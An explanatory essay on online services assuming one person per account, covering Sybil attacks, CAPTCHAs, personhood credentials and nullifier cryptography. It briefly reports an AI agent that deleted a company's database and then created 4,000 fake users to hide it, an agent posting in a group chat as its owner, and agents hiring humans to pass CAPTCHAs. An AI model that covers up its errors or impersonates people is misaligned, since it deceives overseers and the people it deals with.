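# One person, one account: what happens when AI agents act for verified people

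## Why online services assume one person behind each account

An online account is a record that a service keeps of a user, with a name, a way to log in and a history of activity. The service usually knows little about the human behind the account. It still treats the account as a person, because much of its work involves counting, limiting or rating people, and it can only count accounts.

Several kinds of system depend on treating each account as one person. Polls, petitions and product reviews count each account as one person's opinion. Companies limit free trials and other one-per-customer offers to one per account. Rate limits, which cap how many actions an account, person or device may take in a period, are based on a guess about how much one person could reasonably need. Reputation scores link past conduct to an account so that strangers can judge how its owner is likely to behave.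 The Georgetown researcher DiResta writes in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* that the checks behind such systems served "one-person-one-vote logics" in everything from restaurant reviews to public debate. Identifying the person behind an account mattered mostly to banks and others with a lot at stake.

Online services assume that one human stands behind each account and acts at human speed. For most of the web's history this was roughly true, and when it failed, it was usually because someone had created accounts for invented people. An AI agent, meaning AI software that takes actions online (such as posting, buying or filing) with little supervision, can also break the assumption by acting for a real person through that person's own account. But services built their defences to deal with invented people, and the theory behind those defences is about the same problem.

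### Many names, one participant

In a Sybil attack, one party gains influence by posing as many independent participants. The term entered the literature in 2002 with Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, which studied peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store one another's files or share a computation. A file copied to five machines survives the loss of four, provided they really are five separate machines. Douceur therefore distinguished the entity, the actual machine, from the identity, the lasting name under which it sends messages and all that is visible to other machines on the network.

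A computer can check whether two identities belong to two different entities by asking a trusted agency, running its own tests, or relying on reports from others. Douceur analyzed the limits of the last two methods when there is no trusted agency.

The tests must require some limited resource, such as computing power or storage, because two entities can prove that they are two only by doing something that one could not do alone. But an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the system wants to admit can pass as ρ participants (rounded down). If a puzzle is easy enough for an old laptop, a machine forty times as powerful can solve forty of them in the same time. The system must also test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise, an attacker can pass once, free the resource, and pass again under a new name, as often as it likes.

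Vouching does no better, because if a system admits any newcomer for whom *q* existing members vouch, then *q* colluding members can admit an unlimited number of fake identities. Even a single weak attacker can gain extra identities if the honest members do not coordinate their tests, since it can show a different name to each group of *q* members in turn. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 10, it ends up with 100 accepted identities.

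Douceur concluded that without a central authority Sybil attacks are always possible, unless participants have nearly equal resources and test one another at the same time, which he thought unrealistic in any large system. In practice, a system that needs to count participants needs either an authority that vouches for one name per participant or a resource so scarce and evenly spread that nobody can hold many shares of it. Services often rely on an authority without noticing. Douceur's example was a storage network that identified machines by their internet addresses and so depended on the body that allocates addresses. A proposed privacy feature in the addressing system would have removed much of that protection as a side effect.

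Douceur's entities were machines, so his proofs need some care when applied to people. Human attention is spread far more evenly than computing power. Nobody has forty times as many waking hours as anyone else, though people with money can hire others. For people, the scarce resource was time and energy. Douceur's paper opens with a line from Judith Donath, who reported the claim that one can have as many electronic personas "as one has time and energy to create".

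### Names that cost something to replace

Easily replaced names also make reputation less effective, because someone who uses only one name at a time can still drop it when exposed and start again under another. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells the case of a woman who won sympathy in an online eating-disorder group with invented troubles. When the group found her out, she moved to one for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group banished her, she joined a third. She was last heard from claiming to be dying of AIDS.

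Friedman and Resnick model the problem as a game. In every round, players meet in random pairs and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheaters get 0. Everyone can read the record attached to a name. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

If names are permanent, cooperation holds, because players can punish anyone whose record shows a recent offence. If names are free, a player can cheat, take the 2 points and come back as a newcomer with a clean record. What keeps cooperation going in that case is a rather unkind convention: established players exploit newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it. These "dues" make a fresh name worth less than an old one in good standing, so cheating and starting again no longer pays. Friedman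 and Resnick proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does significantly better. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to

1 − α / (2 − α).

With a tenth of the players replaced each round, that comes to about 0.95. The other 5 per cent is lost because players can easily take new names, and the loss falls on honest newcomers as well as cheats. Newcomers were at a similar disadvantage on the auction site eBay, where a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer at once.

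An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat will shut out honest people who are poor. Friedman and Resnick preferred "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers". An intermediary issues each person a single pseudonym for each social arena, using cryptography so that even the intermediary can't tell whose it is. People stay anonymous, but anyone who discards this pseudonym has to return under an ordinary one that others distrust. Today's proposals for personhood credentials follow much the same design. Each issuer gives a person at most one digital credential, which proves that the holder is a real person without revealing who they are.

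Every player in the game plays exactly one match per round. A cheat can change names but cannot play a thousand matches at once, so giving each player a permanent name is enough to keep cheats in check.

### Accounts times actions

The two parts of the assumption fit into a small formula. Take an operator, meaning whoever runs the software that acts through a set of accounts, or in the older case whoever does the typing. The operator's total activity per day is

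T = k × r,

where *k* is the number of accounts and *r* is the average number of actions per account per day.

Most familiar defences limit *k*. A service asks each new account for an email address, a phone number, a payment card, a solved puzzle or a photograph of an identity document, to deter anyone who wants fifty accounts. These requirements differ in strength. Email addresses cost almost nothing. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that virtual cards can defeat card checks and that AI tools can produce a convincing selfie of a person holding a driving licence. Whatever their strength, these checks happen at sign-up. A service may repeat a puzzle before a log-in or a purchase, which reduces *r* a little, but inspecting a passport at sign-up doesn't limit what the account does later.

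Services could do this because *r* stayed under control without their intervention. Adler and colleagues note that deceptive campaigns depended on human labour, which limited both their scale and their quality. Tasks simple enough for a script were the exception. In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science and recorded internet addresses to stop repeat voting. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT wrote their own the next day. Those programs could vote, but they could not have written a thousand different reviews or answered somebody who disagreed with them. Each action of that sort still took a person's time.

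As an invented but plausible example, suppose that someone writing by hand manages 20 considered posts a day on a discussion forum. With one account, T = 1 × 20 = 20. If the same person opens 50 accounts, T stays at 20, because the same hours of writing are spread across more accounts, each posting less than once a day. Reaching 50 × 20 = 1,000 posts a day would take 50 accounts and the work of 50 people. But if the person keeps a single, properly verified account and has software write 1,000 posts a day through it, T = 1 × 1,000 = 1,000, even though every check on the number of accounts, *k*, has worked as intended.

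Which factor matters more depends on the system. A poll accepts one vote per account, so *r* is fixed at 1 and T equals *k*. Even someone working alone would therefore benefit from the 50 accounts, and a firm limit on accounts is a nearly complete defence. In a forum, a complaints office or a queue for appointments, *r* matters too, and a limit on accounts protects the service only if something else keeps *r* low.

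### How the checks on new accounts wore down

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that ask users to prove they are human, take their name from "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". The search engine AltaVista built the first practical one, which displayed slightly distorted characters, to stop programs from registering web pages automatically. *CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, supplied the theory. It defined a CAPTCHA as a test that a program can generate and grade, that most humans can pass, and that current programs cannot. Following the reasoning used in cryptography, a CAPTCHA is safe as long as nobody can solve a particular problem in AI, just as some ciphers are safe as long as nobody can factor very large numbers. Even a modest gap between humans and programs is enough, because repeating the test widens it. A program that passes one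 time in ten will pass twice in a row only one time in a hundred.

They knew that the gap might not last. They wrote that many AI researchers expected all such problems to be solved eventually, and they called the arrangement a win for both sides because breaking a CAPTCHA would mean solving a useful problem. That would help AI research, but it would hurt websites that needed the test to keep working.

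CAPTCHA designers moved from distorted text to grids of photographs and then to small logic games, while services added a checkbox that scored mouse movements and, later, background scoring that users never saw. Throughout, attackers' scripts could pass each puzzle to a human worker for a fraction of a cent. By 2026 the better AI models could solve many of the puzzles themselves. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) reports that leading models passed a logic puzzle called Bingo 80 to 90 per cent of the time, although such models scored below 10 per cent on new puzzles designed for the study. *HLL* (Song, Su et al., 2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA. The best averaged 90 per cent on clean pages and the next best 74, but results dropped on cluttered pages and when the test also examined how the agent had reached its answer. Later evidence is also uneven. GPT-6 cleared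 all 48 levels of a web game that parodies these tests, according to *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (爱范儿, 2026), a Chinese technology report. In the same month, *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) described a powerful Claude model that went back and forth over an odd-one-out puzzle until the puzzle expired.

How much it matters that machines can pass CAPTCHAs depends on what a service wants from them. Liu and colleagues regard a 50 per cent machine pass rate as a critical failure, because one success lets the agent in. Adler and colleagues note that many services only want to make abuse unprofitable. By that standard, CAPTCHAs still deter some abuse, but they deter less as AI gets cheaper.

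Phone numbers have a similar history. They were harder to get than email addresses, so services began texting a code to each new user. Then virtual numbers and "SIM farms" (banks of thousands of SIM cards that receive codes for paying customers) made verifications easy to buy. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives the average price of one verification in the year to July 2025 as $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large supplier's numbers worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent.

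At the American price, the 50 accounts in the forum example would cost about $13. Fifty people's work for a day costs vastly more, which suggests that the labour was the main limit on running many accounts and the phone check added little. In Japan the same accounts would cost nearly $250, and the Cambridge team attributes the high price to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. As one would expect from Douceur's argument, a phone number is good evidence of a separate person only where some authority issues numbers carefully.

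### Four claims a check may establish

People speak loosely of "verifying" a user, and the word covers at least four different claims.

- **Uniqueness:** this person holds at most one account or credential in the system.
- **Identity:** this is a particular, known person.
- **Presence:** a human is performing or approving this particular action now.
- **Authority:** whoever is acting has permission to act for the person or organisation concerned.

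An account can identify the right person even when someone else is using it. For example, an assistant may file an expense claim through a manager's account while the manager is absent, with or without permission. A person can also open two accounts under the same legal name if nobody compares them, so a named account is not necessarily that person's only one.

The table compares these claims with four common checks. The newest is the passkey, a cryptographic key stored on a phone, computer or security device. The user typically unlocks it with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN to log in.

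| Check | Uniqueness | Identity | Presence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Weak: one person can hold or rent several | Not by itself | Weak: something received the code | No |
| CAPTCHA | No: one person can solve any number | No | Only at the moment of the test, and less reliably as AI improves | No |
| Passkey | No: one person can create many | No: it shows that the same key has returned | At log-in, if a person has to unlock the key | No |
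| Identity document | Good, if the service compares each new document with those on file | Yes, if the document is genuine and belongs to the user | Only with a live check, and only at that moment | No |

The passkey row surprises people because passkeys are excellent security. A passkey protects an account against thieves, but it doesn't show that each account belongs to a different person. Adler and colleagues argue that hardware authenticators in general are not scarce enough to show that one holder is distinct from another. DiResta notes that proof of a trusted device is not, on its own, proof of a human.

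Common identity checks don't record whom a person has allowed to act for them. A passport, for example, shows only who someone is. Consumer services had little reason to ask for more while the person who logged in was also the person clicking, because that person's own actions showed their consent.

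## What fails when verified people send agents

When software clicks for a person, a service can no longer treat the click as a sign of that person's consent. Some other inferences also fail, though more survive than one might expect. The case of someone who follows every identity rule helps separate the two groups.

Marta, a fictional second-hand bookseller, has one account each on a marketplace, a book-review site, a discussion forum and her city's consultation page. Each service has compared her passport with the documents it holds on file. She then connects 40 agents to these accounts. She can give them a browser where she is already logged in, hand over her passwords, or create keys that let software use a service directly. OpenClaw, open-source software for running an agent, works on the owner's computer, where it can manage files and connect to messaging apps such as Signal, as Huamani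 explained in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (2026).

Forty agents is a lot for a bookseller, but some programmers run far more. Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code at the AI company Anthropic, has said he sometimes manages from hundreds to tens of thousands of agents at once, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic's Claude Code Orchestrates Thousands of AI Agents and Widens Engineering Output*. He works for the company that sells the agents, so he is not a typical user.

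### What each check still establishes

The passport check works throughout. Marta is a real person, the accounts are hers, and she has only one on each service. If the city runs an online poll, her 40 agents share one vote. They also share one free trial or one raffle entry, as long as they can't open their own accounts.

Her passkey still keeps thieves out. But after she uses it once, the marketplace leaves her logged in for two weeks, and during that time it can't tell her own purchases from those of her agents.

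CAPTCHAs do worse, because Marta's agents solve some of the puzzles themselves and forward the rest to her or to a paid worker. When a puzzle is forwarded, a human does solve it, but the solution doesn't show who chose the purchase that follows. Agents have also begun to hire people directly. DiResta describes agents that use a site called RentAHuman to give people tasks in the physical world. A human at the keyboard may therefore be following an agent's instructions.

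Rate limits still cap how much each account can post. Suppose the forum allows 100 posts a day per account, a number it chose to stop runaway scripts. Marta's agents reach the limit every morning, and post 101 fails. But the forum hired its moderators on the assumption that nearly everyone would stay far below the limit because people write slowly.

Many services also look for signs of automation in an account's behaviour, such as how the mouse moves or whether the user ever sleeps. These signs still detect software fairly often, but they are poor evidence that an account is fake. Amplifying, which tracks pull requests (proposed code changes) from coding agents, found that between May and October 2026 the Copilot agent opened 22 per cent fewer per day at weekends than on weekdays, while Claude Code opened about 1 per cent more. Amplifying attributes the difference to business and consumer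 use, and people do program at weekends, so the figures don't show that the agents were working unattended. They do make it a bad idea to close an account just because it is as active at weekends as on weekdays.

The same caution applies to estimates of how much online opinion is automated. When the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel faced a backlash over a new logo, one analysis classed 44.5 per cent of the posts in the first 24 hours as automated. DiResta reports this figure but adds that real people clearly held the same opinions. A count of automated posts doesn't distinguish invented customers from real, annoyed ones who used software to post.

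### When a thousand reviewers are worth ten

The book-review site accepts one review per account for each book, so Marta can't review the same book twice. But an agent may write her review of a novel she hasn't opened, and agents built on the same AI model may do this for thousands of other verified people. The site's count of reviewers would still be correct, but the reviews would provide less information about the book than their number suggests.

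A standard result in statistics gives the size of the loss. Suppose that *n* people rate a book, that their ratings are equally error-prone, and that the errors of any two have correlation *c*. The average rating is then only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ratings. If *c* is 0, a thousand raters are worth a thousand. If *c* is 0.1, they are worth about ten, and adding more raters hardly helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/*c*.

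The value 0.1 is only an illustration. People's opinions were never fully independent, since they read the same newspapers and see the same advertisements. Also, not every agent substitutes its own opinion. If Marta dictates her verdict and an agent tidies the prose, her judgment is as independent as before. Independence falls when the agent forms the verdict, and a uniqueness check can't detect that.

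### The four claims, with forty agents at work

Marta gave her agents permission, so nothing about her accounts is false, but none of the four services has a record of that permission. If she asks an agent to draft an objection to a new bus lane and it also files the objection, the city's log will look the same as if she had told it to file.

The table sets six defences against the four claims, for the period in which the agents are working.

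| Defence | Uniqueness | Identity | Presence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document at sign-up | Holds: she has one account per service | Holds: the account is hers | Shown at sign-up at most | No record |
| Personhood credential | Holds, within one issuer | Withheld by design | Only if she must approve each use herself | No record |
| Passkey | Never established | The same key has returned | At log-in only | No record: agents inherit her access |
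| CAPTCHA | Never established | Never established | Fails: an agent or a hired worker can pass | No record |
| Rate limit | Never established | Never established | Fails: activity below the cap may still be software | No record, though the cap applies to everyone |
| Behaviour scoring | Weak | Weak: her usual habits no longer predict the account's | Partial: it may detect software | Fails: a permitted agent can resemble a thief's |

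### Sybil collapse

DiResta, who helped write the 2024 proposal for personhood credentials, divides the damage into two kinds, one of which she calls Sybil collapse. When one human can run a thousand convincing agents, systems break if they assume that participants are distinct people or that each takes part only once. Her examples include reviews, petitions and government dockets for public comments. She also cites crypto organisations whose members vote with tokens, where manipulators have tried to control several wallets to gain votes or collect extra free tokens.

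The term covers two situations that need different remedies. If the thousand agents pose as a thousand people, this is Douceur's Sybil attack with cheaper labour, and limiting credentials to one per person directly addresses it. If they all act openly for one verified person, whether that limit helps depends on what the system counts. Marta's agents can add only one signature to a petition that takes one per account, but they can give her extra influence over a docket that accepts any number of comments, unless officials group the comments by account before weighing them.

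An agent can also turn one situation into the other without its principal wanting it to. DiResta recounts a case in which an agent deleted a company's live database by mistake and then created 4,000 fake users to cover it up.

The largest public example of people with many agents is Moltbook, a discussion site that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in late January 2026. Only AI agents were supposed to post and vote there, while humans watched. Within days the site reported 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found that a badly configured database gave anyone access to the site's records. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook didn't limit the rate of registration, so a short program could register millions of agents.

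The average is unreliable because one tester may account for much of it. Gal Nagli of Wiz wrote on X that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent, according to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*. Huamani puts the number at 1 million, and Fortune (2026) reported Nagli as saying that he could register that many in minutes. If his test accounts were among the 1.5 million, removing 500,000 of them leaves about 59 agents per owner, and removing a million leaves about 29. Moltbook also had not checked that the owners were distinct people. It recorded their email addresses and X handles, and one person can have several of each.

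Most of the agents also did very little. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that they had posted just over 124,000 times when the site was claiming 1.5 million agents. That is one post for every twelve agents, or about seven per owner, which a person could type in a few days. Comments and votes would raise the total. In the earlier formula, T = k × r, Moltbook is good evidence that *k*, the number of accounts, has no natural limit when software can register them for free, but it is poor evidence about *r*, the number of actions per account.

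It isn't evidence that the owners cheated either. The site existed to host agents, and Wiz attributed the missing safeguards to how new such sites were. Outsiders mistakenly took the number of agents as a measure of the number of participants.

### Digg's spammers

A loss of trust had more serious consequences at Digg, a site where members shared links and voted them up. Digg had been very popular in the 2000s, and its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back in 2025. The new version opened to the public on 14 January 2026 and closed on 14 March, according to TechSpot. The chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed bots and admitted that Digg could not trust its own votes and comments, as Engadget's *Digg shuts down for a 'hard reset'* reported.

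Mezzell blamed spammers. In his account, which sdinfoserv quoted in *Digg Relaunch Fails*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, people who sell higher search rankings noticed at once that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. In a longer quotation that Messina posted on the product-discovery site Product Hunt, Mezzell wrote that Digg had banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own tools and outside vendors, but that "None of it was enough."

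Digg's case therefore concerns fake accounts and people gaming search results. It doesn't show that honest delegation by verified members did any harm. Mezzell grouped "AI agents and automated accounts" together, so it's unclear how many of the intruders were agents in the sense used here and how many were ordinary scripts. Bots may not have been the only problem, either. The company wrote on X that it had not yet found "the right product-market fit", as Daily Dot noted, which usually means that too few people wanted the product.

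If Digg had admitted only verified people, with one account each, it would probably have kept out most of the spam accounts. It would still have had to decide what to do about a verified member whose agent voted on every link without the member seeing any of them. Those votes would come from a real, unique person's account but wouldn't reflect what that person found interesting.

### Attribution collapse

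The other failure DiResta describes, attribution collapse, concerns authorship and responsibility. It happens when other people can no longer tell whether an agent is acting *as* a person (impersonating them), *on behalf of* the person (as a tool doing a task the person delegated), or *instead of* the person (substituting its own judgment for theirs, often without anyone noticing).

In one afternoon, one of Marta's agents could answer a friend's message in her name and let the friend believe that she wrote it. Another could tell a supplier that it is software placing an order for Marta's shop. A third could read the city's plans, decide that the bus lane is a bad idea and object. In each case the service receives text from an account with a valid log-in.

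The relations can overlap, because impersonation depends on what other people know, while replacing the principal's judgment depends on who made the decision. DiResta describes a group chat she belongs to, where a member had given an OpenClaw agent access to his WhatsApp account and it replied to a thread for him. The others noticed that the style was wrong and asked about it, and the agent promptly admitted to being a bot. The moderator removed it and made the group humans-only. Until the others asked, the agent had been posting as its owner. It also had his permission to use the account, and it may well have chosen the words without him.

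Disclosing that an agent is AI solves only part of the problem. DiResta describes a webinar that an AI notetaker attended in someone's place. It was clearly labeled, so nobody mistook it for a person. The participants let it stay, but they had to decide that on the spot. A label on Marta's objection to the bus lane would likewise show the city that software wrote the text, but not whether she had read it.

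Moltbook had the reverse problem. Anyone could post as an "agent" by sending the site a simple web request, and Wiz found no mechanism for checking whether AI had been involved. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, told Huamani that the content was probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing and AI writing on themes that a human had chosen. Much of the excitement and alarm about Moltbook came from posts in which agents appeared to found a religion or plot against humans, but readers could not tell which of those ideas had come from a person.

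The exposed database made matters worse by revealing the secret keys of every registered agent. A stranger with a key could post as that agent, and for a while anyone could rewrite existing posts, which Wiz confirmed by altering one. Speakers on a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss observed that an investigator could not tell whether an action on the site was autonomous, human-directed or malicious. Leaked keys are an ordinary security fault, and Moltbook closed the holes within hours of Wiz's reports, but a more secure database would still not have shown who thought of the religion.

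Attribution collapse is only partial for a verified person. If one of Marta's agents libels a rival bookseller, the forum can find Marta, whereas the operator of an agent that attacked a volunteer programmer in a blog post stayed hidden. A forum can also make account holders answer for whatever happens under their names. Somebody is then always responsible, but the rule doesn't help readers tell whether Marta meant what her account published.

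### Too fast for the system, with nobody cheating

Neither of DiResta's terms quite fits a system that has identified every participant and authorised every agent but still can't handle the volume of work. The clearest example comes from Anthropic (2026), which reported in an engineering post of 13 October that it merged an average of about 2,500 code changes a day into its own shared code in May and more than 30,000 a day by September. Hiring is very unlikely to explain a twelvefold increase over one summer. The company traced the resulting bottleneck to tools "built for human scale", including the source control system that stores and combines everyone's changes.

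The September figure probably describes an exceptional day. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, by the software developer Willison (2026), reproduces the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on the 9th. Even 17,000 is about seventeen times the level on January weekdays. Automated testing alone copied the code out of storage about 25 million times a day. A team of seven at Anthropic built a replacement, and the company moved to it within five months. One of the engineers said that Claude, the company's own AI model, was by far the heaviest user of the new system.

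No outsider can confirm these numbers. Anthropic also wanted the extra work and could pay to rebuild its tools, whereas a city's complaints office that received twelve times as many genuine complaints would neither want the extra work nor have the money to rebuild. But the case does show the effects of speed separately from those of fraud, which Moltbook and Digg do not.

The research group METR estimates an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. This widely quoted measurement doesn't directly show how long agents can work unattended, because METR counts task length in hours of skilled human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent might finish a 16-hour task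 in an afternoon. In May 2026 METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models were rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were getting harder to measure. METR's tasks are mostly in software and have clear goals, and agents do worse on messier work.

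A long horizon matters less for Marta's accounts than one might expect. METR would class a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Reviews, forum posts and complaints are also short, separate tasks, and 40 agents can work on them side by side. A longer horizon mainly lets her give instructions less often. For example, she can ask an agent to restock the shop's travel section and check back the next day. Even without a long horizon, an agent with a queue of short tasks can keep working for as long as somebody pays for the computing.

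### Why flat-rate subscriptions acquired caps

The companies that sell AI agents ran into the same problem with their own customers. A flat monthly price works because most people use only a limited amount of the service. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for subscribers to its Claude plans, in addition to the existing limits that reset every five hours. It said some customers were running Claude Code continuously and others were sharing or reselling accounts. It expected the weekly limits to affect fewer than 5 per cent of subscribers.

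Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later Anthropic study. A week has 168 hours, so one agent that never stops runs for more than eight times as long. Forty such agents run for a combined 6,720 hours, or 336 times the average. Hours are an imperfect guide to cost, since some tasks need far more computing than others, but a price based on the average user clearly can't cover someone running forty agents nonstop.

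Unlike the account sharers, who broke the assumption of one person per account in the old way, the customers who left Claude Code running overnight had paid and were using their own accounts, and the product let them do it. Their case is the closest here to Marta's, and the harm was an unexpected bill for Anthropic. Anthropic could respond without finding out whether a human was present, because it could measure how much computing each account used.

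Providers have since added metered use to their flat-rate plans. In late 2026 Anthropic began giving Max and Team subscribers who pay $100, $200 or $500 a month expiring credits of the same value for its API, which charges by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Willison called this a generous benefit, and it adds to the plans without imposing a new cap. But part of what these customers get for a fixed fee now runs out faster the more their software does.

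## The case for counting people, however many agents they run

Anthropic could cap its heaviest Claude Code users because it could measure how much each account used. But a customer with three accounts still gets three allowances. If a service could add up one person's usage across all their accounts and agents, it could cap the total and would no longer need to determine whether a person or a program did the work.

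Most services limit the number of accounts a person can have (*k* in the earlier formula, T = k × r) and rely on human slowness to limit the actions per account (*r*). Supporters of counting people would instead cap T, the person's total actions. If a forum allows each person 20 posts a day, it gets at most 20 from Marta, whether she types them herself from one account or has 40 agents write them from ten accounts.

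The main attraction of counting people is that a service no longer has to detect software, which is getting harder and often flags legitimate users. Adler and colleagues give the example of Bob, who lost the ability to speak fluently after a medical incident and now makes phone calls through an AI tool that uses his own voice. Companies that filter out AI voices to stop scammers keep flagging him. He needs a way to show that he is a person even though his voice is synthetic. Detectors of AI-written text also miss a lot, because an operator can run hundreds of accounts that only repost what real people wrote. Only a count of the people behind those accounts would show that they share an operator.

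### One credential each, and no trail

Adler and 31 co-authors established this position in their 2024 paper on personhood credentials, which they revised in 2025. Its corresponding authors worked at OpenAI and Microsoft, though the paper doesn't endorse any particular product. The idea relied on two things AI could not do at the time: pass as a person offline and forge advanced cryptography. The second limit depends on which cryptography a system uses, so an issuer would have to replace its methods if anyone found a weakness in them.

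A system has to meet two requirements. The first is that an issuer gives each person at most one credential. At enrolment, the issuer checks whether the applicant already has one, using identity documents, a body measurement such as an iris scan, or vouching by existing members. Vouching is the least reliable way to catch duplicates, because someone with two separate circles of friends may get a credential through each. The issuer must also make credentials expire or recheck holders periodically, so that a stolen or sold credential eventually stops working.

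The second requirement is unlinkable pseudonymity. Each service receives a service-specific pseudonym, a code that stays the same for one person at that service. Nobody must be able to link it to the person's codes elsewhere, even if the issuer and all the services pool their records. For example, an issuer that relies on passports can record which passport numbers people have used to enrol without recording which credential each person received.

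The limit applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that nobody has to choose between trusting a single one and staying out. If a service accepts credentials from three issuers, one person may be able to open three accounts, which Adler and colleagues accept as far less serious than opening a hundred. A service can reduce the overlap by accepting issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents.

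### How one secret produces a different code for each service

The paper outlines the cryptography without prescribing formulas. Here is one standard way to supply them for a concert venue that wants to count buyers.

1. At enrolment, Marta's phone picks a long random number *s* and keeps it secret. It computes a public key, P = g^s, where *g* is a fixed number that everyone knows. The arithmetic is of a special kind that makes it impractical to work back from P to *s*. The issuer checks that Marta has no credential yet and adds P to its public list.
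2. When she wants a ticket, the phone takes a label for the venue and the event and scrambles it into a number *h* with a public formula called a hash function. It then computes N = h^s, which is her code for that event. The same secret and the same label always give the same N.
3. The phone sends N to the venue with a proof of this statement: "I know a secret *s* such that g^s is on the issuer's list and h^s equals N."
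4. The venue checks the proof and looks up N in its own records to see how many tickets that code has already bought.

Both halves of the statement are necessary. Without the first, Marta could make up as many secrets as she liked. Without the second, she could use her real secret to show that she is on the list, then attach a new made-up code to each request. Cryptographers call N a nullifier. The idea comes from electronic cash, where a similar code shows that somebody has already spent a coin.

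The proof in step 3 has to convince the venue without revealing *s*, which makes it a zero-knowledge proof. A simpler case shows how that is possible. Suppose Marta only wants to prove that she knows the secret behind a public key P. She picks a random number *u* and sends R = g^u. The venue replies with a random challenge, *c*. She answers with z = u + cs, and the venue checks that

g^z = R × P^c.

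Anyone who can reliably answer must know *s*, because if she could answer two different challenges for the same R, she could subtract one answer from the other and work out *s*. The exchange reveals nothing about *s*, because the venue could have chosen *z* and *c* first, calculated the R that fits, and written an equally convincing record by itself.

In this simple version the venue still sees P, which would identify Marta's credential. The full proof hides P as well. Many systems store the list of keys as a Merkle tree, which hashes the keys in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains. To show that a key is on the list, a phone needs only the neighbouring values along the path from that key to the top, which is 25 values for 18 million keys. The zero-knowledge proof shows that such a path exists without revealing which one.

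World ID, the largest system discussed here, also uses a Merkle tree. According to its developer documentation, *Crate world_id_primitives*, each code, called a nullifier, depends on the user, the service and the action, so the same person gets one code for voting in a poll and another for claiming a free trial. The documentation also describes a "session" nullifier and warns that it doesn't guarantee uniqueness, so a developer who counted session nullifiers by mistake would have no limit per person.

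World ID adds a step to the calculation. Its latest version lets people replace their keys, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. If the nullifier came directly from the key, anyone could replace the key and get a fresh allowance. A code based on a permanent account number would avoid this, but a service could try every account number until one matched. That is probably why World's code, published on docs.rs, uses a network of computers that jointly hold another secret, *q*. The method is an oblivious pseudorandom function, which *Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF* describes as a way to turn a private input into a random-looking output that is always the same for that input. In the standard version, the phone turns the input into a number *m*, disguises it as m^b with a random *b*, and sends that. The network returns m^(bq), and the phone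 removes *b* to get m^q. The disguise keeps the network from learning the input, and the phone never learns *q*.

### Forty agents at the box office

Suppose the venue puts 1,000 tickets on sale, with a limit of two per person, and Marta has each of her 40 agents ask for two.

The venue answers each request with a fresh random number and asks for a proof that includes it, so nobody can reuse an old proof. The agents forward the venue's requests for proof to Marta's phone, which she has set to reply automatically. The phone produces 40 proofs, each tied to the key of the agent that asked. The proofs differ, but every one contains the same code, N.

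When the first request arrives, the venue has no record for N, so it sells that agent two tickets and writes down "N: 2". The other 39 agents present valid proofs but get no tickets. If the limit had applied to each agent, Marta would have had 80 tickets, or 8 per cent of the hall. If the venue accepted three issuers and she had a credential from each, she could get six.

The venue has to check and update the count in a single step. Otherwise, if 40 requests arrive at once, it might check them all against a count of zero and accept them all. The limit also doesn't make the sale fair, because although Marta gets no more than two tickets, her agents may well get them before someone who is still typing in a card number.

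The venue could learn even less about her by using two labels, "ticket 1" and "ticket 2", each giving a person one single-use code. Nobody could then buy a third ticket, and the venue couldn't tell that the same person had bought the first two. But if every event has new labels, the venue can't recognise a buyer it banned last month. To enforce a ban, it needs a code that lasts, such as one each person presents when opening an account.

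### Agents with a person behind them

A service can count purchases without knowing that an agent is involved. Adler and colleagues also worry about agents that admit to being AI but claim to serve users who don't exist. In their invented example, a marketplace called TradeHub welcomes AI assistants that list goods and negotiate, but it can't tell which of them have real people behind them. A personhood credential would let each assistant prove that it acts for a real person without naming that person.

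If one of Marta's agents cheats a buyer and she does nothing about it, TradeHub can suspend her code. All 40 of her agents then lose their verified status, and any new ones she starts will be unverified too. This gives her a reason to supervise them, even though TradeHub doesn't know her name.

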